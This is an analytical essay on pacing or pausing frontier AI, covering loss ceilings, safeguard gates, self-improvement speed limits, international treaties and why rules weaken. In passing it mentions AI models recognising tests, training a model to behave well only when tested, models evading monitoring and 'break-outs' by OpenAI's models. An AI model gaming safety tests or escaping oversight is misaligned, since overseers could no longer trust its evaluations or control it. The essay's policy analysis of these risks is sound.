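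| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Converse fluently (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so anyone who sets the limit at a loss of 0.70 has to guess which abilities it will prevent.

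Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, where higher is better:

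| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't measure advances outside pretraining, and those advances have been large. Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's pretraining score after almost three years, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from other training.

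Loss is also easy to game. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse although the model is no weaker, and Kaplan thought this would take almost no effort, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Developers have had good reason to measure loss honestly because they use it to guide their research, but a ceiling would give them a reason to report a bad score.

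Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Its models with more pretraining also tended to score better on automated misalignment tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan warned that this trend is hard to interpret because models are getting better at recognising tests.

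Perplexity may still be a better measure than the number of chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought so because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan would also track other things, including capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Even with a perfect measure, a simple ceiling wouldn't reward the safety programme. The developer would race to the ceiling and then wait there, however safe its finished model was. Its rivals could close a six-month lead in six months, and everyone would then start level when the ceiling rose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, developers have more reason to cut safety when their rivals are close.

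OpenAI's second principle changes this, because it would let developers pass a threshold by showing that they have good safeguards. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### A safeguard gate

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. According to UA.News and Parekh, it has five principles:

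1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test models, and the authorities can block training as well as release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts work inside each company.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
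5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law either caps the compute that companies use to increase capability or blocks models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capability.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both versions of the fifth principle but prefers blocking models, because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

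The example supports him, because with a gate the $4 billion programme gets the model to market ten weeks sooner, which is worth $10 billion. A developer that expects the gate also has a reason to start safety work early, since it never has to stop if its safeguards are ready in time. Developers would pass the gate at different times, so the whole industry wouldn't jump ahead at once.

A gate could also reverse the displacement argument. Careful developers lose the lead if only they obey a fixed pause, but an enforced gate lets the developer with the best safeguards through first.

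However, a developer gets the reward for passing the test whether or not its model is safe. If it could spend $1 billion training the model to behave well whenever it recognises a test, it would gain the same ten weeks for a quarter of the price. The danger probably grows with capability, since Pachocki expects models with lower loss to be more aware of being tested and harder to audit with current methods.

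Paperwork is even easier to game. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a compliance document for California's law that is separate from its safety policy.

A limit that lifts only when developers pass a safety test might also stay in place indefinitely. If nobody knows how to make a much more capable system safe, no developer would pass an accurate test. Pause advocates would consider that a success, but developers would press the regulator to make the test easier.

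### The speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's fourth principle amounts to a short fixed pause on one use of a model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Safety work would get narrow exceptions, and an agency could extend the pause substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called those 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumed six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, so a 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

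The delay would probably be shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new generation takes 120 days with the newest model's help, and researchers work two-thirds as fast with the previous one. During a 90-day wait they get through 60 days' worth of work, so the wait delays them by only 30 days. A 14-day wait delays them by about five days, or 28 days over six generations.

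If the newest model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would set a developer back 81 days. The speed limit therefore slows developers most when self-improvement is fastest, which suits its purpose. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

The waiting rule in Amodei's outline does less to reward safety. Reports of the outline mention that an agency could lengthen the wait, but they mention no way for a developer to shorten it. The rule also applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

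### Who would admit that a model had crossed the line?

Gates and ceilings apply only once somebody finds that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has crossed one that triggers a stop costing $20 billion. Running the test then has an expected cost of $10 billion. The developer would rather skip the test, choose an easy one, or leave the threshold vague enough to argue about.

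According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said one reason it rewrote its policy in February 2026 was that the old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare them crossed, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic declared a threshold crossed only after doing so no longer meant an automatic pause. That timing is consistent with the incentive it described, but Anthropic also had other reasons to be open, because METR had just published its findings and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

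**Outside measurement** takes the decision away from the company that stands to lose from it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic based its declaration on what it expected from future models. Outsiders also need access to the latest internal models. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy.

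Reversing the burden of proof gives developers a reason to test. If the law treats a model as over the limit until tests show otherwise, a developer that doesn't test has to stop. The same test now gives the developer a 50% chance of avoiding a $20 billion loss. The developer still has a reason to make the model look weak, so an outsider would need to run the test.

**Graduated duties** give a developer less to gain from hiding any one result. Suppose a regulator replaces a single $20 billion stop with five steps that cost $4 billion each, starting with closer monitoring and ending with a halt to training. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the fine needed to deter a developer from hiding one result falls from $100 billion to $20 billion. To avoid all five steps, a developer would have to hide five results, and if the chances are independent, it would be punished at least once with a probability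 of 67%. But the early steps offer less protection than a stop, so the regulator has to place them well before the danger.

### Rewards for restraint

Governments could also pay developers to hold back, for instance by buying only from companies that meet a safety standard. In the example, a contract that earned the developer $2 billion would make up for two weeks of delay. But there is little sign that caution wins federal work now. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic in February 2026 showed that a reputation for safety doesn't protect a supplier, though the ban wasn't about a pause.

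**Faster review** would be worth $1 billion a week to the same developer, and the government would need only some extra staff to provide it. The closest evidence is from June 2026, when the US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in return for promises of cooperation, though the weak legal basis for the controls may have mattered as much. Faster review would also mean less scrutiny for companies with good reputations, and those companies may have the most capable models.

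Sharing safety research would help developers pass a gate sooner, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But a gate gives a developer a reason to keep its best safety methods secret, because publishing them would help its rivals pass too. A regulator could prevent this by making disclosure of these methods to other developers a condition of passing.

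Amodei relies on a different kind of reward, which he calls a "race to the top". He says many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice afterward. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is his own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. But Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that regulatory pressure could also explain the similarity.

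Embedded evaluators are a better example, because OpenAI promised to follow Anthropic immediately even though no law required it to. But OpenAI then gave its evaluators less access than Anthropic gave METR.

Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, but a company that holds back can lose its lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals lost little time by copying Anthropic's safety frameworks and, in part, its evaluators. OpenAI lost more time by pausing training in 2026, but it did so after break-outs by its own models, so the pauses aren't evidence that it was copying Anthropic's delays.

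## Can a pause survive countries that do not join?

A government can fine a developer or take its models off the market, but no court can do the same to a country that refuses to sign a treaty or leaves one. A treaty on an AI pause would therefore have to make its members better off inside than outside. The economist Scott Barrett analyzed what this requires in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He defined a treaty as self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

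### Why treaties shrink

Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 5, and each cut is worth 2 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country will cut alone, because it would pay 5 to get 2. If all ten agree to cut, each gets 20 − 5 = 15. But a country that leaves the agreement gets 18, because it still benefits from the other nine cuts and pays nothing.

The others can make the same calculation, so the treaty shrinks until it has three members, each getting 6 − 5 = 1. If one of the three left, the other two would each give up 5 for a benefit of 4, so they would leave too and everyone would get 0. The three therefore stay, and the seven outsiders get 6 each without contributing anything.

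If each cut were worth 4 to every country instead of 2, the treaty would shrink to two members, because two would be enough to make cutting worthwhile. Fewer countries would cooperate even though cooperation among all ten would be worth more. Similarly, in Barrett's full model, a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members only when it achieves little more than the countries would have achieved without it.

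An AI pause is easier than a climate agreement in one respect, because few countries can build frontier models. A treaty between two or three of them might cover nearly all the dangerous work. Outsiders can do more damage, though. Emissions cuts still help when another country keeps polluting, but a country that keeps building AI can overtake those that stopped, and could cause a catastrophe that hits them too.

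### Making outsiders pay

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, did not penalize countries for staying out. High-income countries agreed to bring their emissions to 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States never ratified the treaty and Canada withdrew in 2011, and neither suffered any trade penalty.

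In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested tariffs of up to 10% in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. With no tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. A fairly low tariff produced high participation as long as the club's carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton. As the carbon price rises, joining eventually costs many countries more than the tariff does.

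The tariff covers all goods, not just those whose production emits a lot of carbon. Much of a country's pollution comes from things it never exports, such as electricity, so a tariff on carbon-heavy goods alone wouldn't put enough pressure on it. A boycott of foreign AI services would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't affect the models a country uses at home. Members of an AI club would therefore have to withhold something outsiders need, such as advanced chips.

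A club penalizes outsiders more as it gains members. In the ten-country example, suppose each member's tariffs lower an outsider's payoff by 0.5. When five countries have joined, a sixth gets 7 by joining and 7.5 by staying out. When seven have joined, an eighth gets 11 by joining and 10.5 by staying out, so all the remaining countries want to join. The hard part is getting the first seven to join, but an AI club might need fewer founders because companies in a handful of places, including the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, control the supply of advanced chips.

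Penalties work less well against countries that can retaliate. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting its exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels" in September 2026.

### How the ozone treaty won over outsiders

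The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty with a trade penalty that worked. It limited CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing suppliers and customers, and it could end the restrictions by joining.

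The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world CFC consumption, had ratified it. Founding members therefore knew they wouldn't be giving up CFCs alone, and the penalty for staying out was large from the first day.

The protocol also had rewards for joining. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay the poorer countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Meanwhile, chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made it cheaper to stop using CFCs. These changes happened close together, so nobody can say how many countries would have joined because of the trade restrictions alone. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

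Cheating on the Montreal Protocol leaves traces in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### How the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention

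The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation but couldn't prove one. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris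 Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

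AI resembles both treaties' subjects in some ways:

| | CFCs | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What outsiders lose** | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Nothing | Advanced chips, if the supplier countries agree |
| **Gain from secret cheating** | Cheap chemicals | A weapon that rivals have given up | Possibly a decisive military and economic lead |
| **What reveals cheating** | Measurements of the air | Accidents and defectors | Large data centres are visible, but better algorithms and internal use are not |
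| **What members can use instead** | Substitute chemicals | Other weapons | Existing AI models |

Chips make AI more like CFCs, because countries outside a treaty need them and a few countries supply them. Software makes it more like biological weapons, and that resemblance grows as developers learn to get the same capability from fewer chips. A treaty would therefore be easier to enforce if governments agreed on it soon.

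Governments can also limit a treaty to what they can check. In *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the policy writer Aditya Sinha gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect from a distance. The superpowers kept testing underground for decades, so the treaty protected people from fallout but didn't stop the development of new weapons. A ban on huge training runs that didn't cover algorithms might have a similarly partial effect.

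### When would a superpower want to stop?

A trade penalty matters less to a country that already wants a pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically important work. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how certain it is that superintelligence is possible. Four situations can result:

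- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because a catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth it.
- **Preemption:** both race, most often when they are nearly level.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

Subversion is the displacement argument applied to countries. It arises when the leader fears a catastrophe and the follower fears it less.

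A simplified example shows why the value of winning matters. Suppose the two states are equally advanced, a racing state always beats a pausing one, and states that both pause have an even chance of being first to build a safe system. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A state in a joint pause can expect 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good.

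If the loser still gets half the winner's benefits, a joint pause is worth 0.75 to each state and *C* only has to be above 0.67. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause more attractive even if nobody became more worried about the risk. The states would still need to trust each other, because in this example each does better by racing if its rival races.

Whether a pause survives depends on how severe governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing and cite expert statements and opinion polls, including a survey in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Polls also don't show what the two governments that matter most believe.

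### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown the day after Amodei published his September essay. Before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump added that China felt the same. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI.

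China's government speaks more favorably about international rules but hasn't endorsed a slowdown either. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry responded to the American chief executives by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). That criticism had some basis, since Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing while America kept restricting China's access to chips.

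Xi Jinping has called for shared governance rules and for keeping AI under human control. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. American negotiators can build on these statements, though they don't commit China to developing AI more slowly.

At the end of Xi's state visit in September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed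 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, though it doesn't limit what anyone builds. The talks on testing would give officials practice at sharing technical information before they attempt anything harder.

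### Amodei's ladder of agreements

The four levels of international agreement that Amodei ranked by difficulty also become harder to enforce as they go up:

1. **Banning narrow, dangerous uses**, such as helping people make biological weapons. Neither government gains from arming terrorists, so both have some reason to comply even without inspections. A state could still make a secret exception for its own military, as the Soviet Union did.
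2. **Testing models before release**, possibly through a global standards body, for risks such as cyberattacks. Both governments would learn more about the other's models, but a state could keep its most dangerous model out of the tests by never releasing it.
3. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could add a lot of safety, the Los Angeles Times reports. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.
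4. **Full pacing, or even a pause.** Each side gives up the most at this level, and gains the most by cheating.

Sinha objects to the comparison with missiles, which satellites can count, because nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could measure the speed-up only roughly, so the third level is closer in difficulty to the fourth than Amodei's ranking implies.

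The first two levels wouldn't slow anyone down, but they may still be worth having because they would set up contacts and reporting habits that a later pause would need. Countries disagree about which of three strategies should come next.

### Keeping a lead through export controls

Amodei's strategy is to restrict China's access to chips so that democracies have enough of a lead to slow down. In his November essay, he welcomed the hotline but still wanted the United States to keep "holding the line on export controls" while negotiating with Beijing.

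Export controls have to be updated as companies find ways around them. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

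This strategy's main weakness is that it gives China no reason to join a pause. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could escape the trade restrictions by joining. If chip controls cost China $50 billion a year whether or not it pauses, that cost doesn't affect its decision. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like from Beijing's point of view while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would eventually leave America with nothing to withhold.

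Supporters can answer that the controls gain time whether or not China cooperates. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the further behind a follower is, the less likely it is to win a race. Washington could also use the controls as leverage by offering to sell China advanced chips for data centres that inspectors can visit, and cutting off supplies if China broke the agreement. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years because they will no longer be the most advanced by then, rather than in return for restraint.

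### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's AI applications. If any country ran a dangerous project, even one that had never signed, members could respond with trade restrictions, then with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force.

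The draft's supporters concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. A deeper objection is that enforcement could concentrate power dangerously, because somebody would need to know where every sizeable group of AI chips was, question researchers and stop projects anywhere in the world. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a lasting worldwide pause might require something close to a world government, which could become tyrannical.

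Advocates of a treaty reply that a race could concentrate power even more, because a single government or company might control superintelligence. They can also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in more than 180 countries without governing any of them. If the United States and China inspected each other, neither could run the system alone.

That protects the two superpowers from each other better than it protects everyone else. The nuclear system lets five countries keep their weapons while most others promise not to build any, and an AI treaty could similarly freeze the existing order. The New Indian Express makes this point about Amodei's plan, arguing that the measures that slow China would also slow India. Smaller countries would have more reason to join if members shared AI's benefits with them, much as the ozone fund paid poorer countries' costs.

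### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a strategy that needs no treaty. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the superpowers' position.

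Sabotage could restrain countries that refuse to join a pause. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow an attack everyone can see, sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is finished, when nobody knows how dangerous it will be. Suppose a state would lose 100 points if its rival gained dominance, and sabotage would lose it 5 points and have a 60% chance of success. The state would expect to gain from sabotage if it thought the rival's project had more than an 8.3% chance of achieving dominance. The two governments could easily disagree about whether the chance was that high, so one might provoke a war by starting a training run it considered harmless.

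Sabotage may also only delay a project or drive it into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. If bombs destroyed an AI project's chips, its researchers would still know the algorithms.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reduce the danger of war by making clear what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see enough to avoid mistakes. A treaty could help by setting a limit on training that both sides could check, so neither would have to guess what the other would tolerate. The threat of sabotage would then give countries outside the treaty a reason to respect the limit too, though sabotaging a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

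## Why do rules weaken after they are adopted, and what makes them last?

A government that can enforce a pause can also drop it, and developers will prepare for a pause only if they expect it to last. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government may fail to keep to a good rule. In one example, a government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams after all.

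Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best rule to announce is no longer the best choice once keeping it requires a sacrifice.

### A developer that expects the government to give way

Suppose a government announces that next year it will block any frontier model without adequate safeguards. A developer can have the safeguards ready in time if it spends $4 billion this year. If it doesn't, blocking its model will cost the country $20 billion, all of it in the developer's lost sales, while allowing the model's release will do the public an expected $12 billion of damage. The table gives the country's total loss.

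| | Developer prepared | Developer did not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| **Government keeps the rule** | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| **Government gives way** | $4 billion | $12 billion |

The government wants the developer to prepare, because that costs only $4 billion. But if the developer hasn't prepared, giving way costs less than blocking, so a government that does what is best at the time gives way. The developer foresees this and spends nothing. If the government could bind itself in advance to block, the developer would spend $4 billion to avoid losing $20 billion, and the government would never have to block. A larger fine doesn't solve the problem, because the government still has to be willing to impose it.

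The developer will prepare if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 20%, since 20% of $20 billion is $4 billion. If it thinks the chance is lower, it won't prepare, so a rule can stop working long before anyone repeals it.

Whether the government enforces the rule also depends on how many other developers have prepared. If four of the five have, customers can switch to them, and blocking the fifth might cost the country only $5 billion, so the government would enforce the rule. If none has, blocking them all would leave customers with nothing new. An industry can therefore defeat a deadline if hardly anyone prepares for it, much as people who build on a flood plain count on their neighbours building there too.

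Rules also weaken because governments change. Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that officials may change their minds about a reform, and that even if they don't, people with other priorities will eventually replace them.

### What happened to four sets of AI rules

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required reports on large training runs. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and Trump gave much the same reason. Complying had become no harder, but because the rule was only an executive order, a new president could end it with his signature. Trump has not restored the order, although his administration now asks for early access to frontier models under its voluntary framework.

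New York's RAISE Act was weakened before it took effect. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text almost word for word with California's weaker law. The compromise dropped the ban on unsafe releases. It also uses revenue instead of spending on computing to determine which companies are covered, which leaves out well-funded start-ups and many Chinese developers. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that the technology industry had pressed for changes.

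Legislators won some things back. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules. By late November 2026 the state had opened a registration portal and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul's government is also considering emergency switches to shut down an out-of-control model.

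The EU's AI Act is the closest parallel to the flood plain example. In June 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce backed a Polish proposal to delay the act. Helzer and Torres (2025) of the Chamber called the act too broad and unclear. A month later about fifty European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked for the act to be paused for two years. The European Commission refused and insisted on keeping the legal deadlines, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. That November the Commission itself proposed a delay, amid pressure from big technology companies and the US government, according to a Reuters report quoted in PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency*.

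The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, were due to begin. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

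A company that believed the Commission in July 2025 therefore prepared up to 16 months earlier than it had to. But in January 2026, when the delay was still only a proposal, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* that it was already slowing companies' spending on compliance. Time inconsistency doesn't explain the whole delay, because the missing standards were also an obstacle. The delay may not have solved the problem either, and Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels only gave itself more time. But the duties that matter most for a pause, those on developers of general-purpose models, were not delayed.

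The fourth set of rules, the states' AI laws, has so far survived attempts to override it. Several AI companies and investors have lobbied for a single national standard. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws so that companies wouldn't face "50 discordant" laws, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A White House policy framework later called for overriding state laws on AI development. But California's law remains in force, and in November New York and Illinois were still preparing for theirs to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

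### Who would defend a pause?

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed several large American reforms after they became law. He found that the lasting ones broke up the old arrangement of interests and created a new one. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition, so the industry had nowhere to seek that protection again. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change the procedures for passing tax bills, and lobbyists soon won new loopholes. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that lasting policies also lead businesses to make investments they can't easily reverse.

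Laws and government programmes are most at risk in their first decade. Patashnik cites research that puts a government programme's chance of ending or changing form at 4% to 5% a year. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes end or change form within ten years. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes a study of 111 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, which found that a law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years and then drops sharply. Laws that only one party supported were more likely to be repealed.

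A pause has most of the features that Patashnik considers risky. Its benefits are spread across everybody, while large losses fall immediately on a few companies. Voters also can't see the benefits, because a successful pause stops something from happening. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and charged them before they received the new benefits. Older people protested, and Congress repealed the law after 16 months, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*. If a pause followed an accident, every quiet year would also make it look less necessary. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents to use that argument against the banking rules Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

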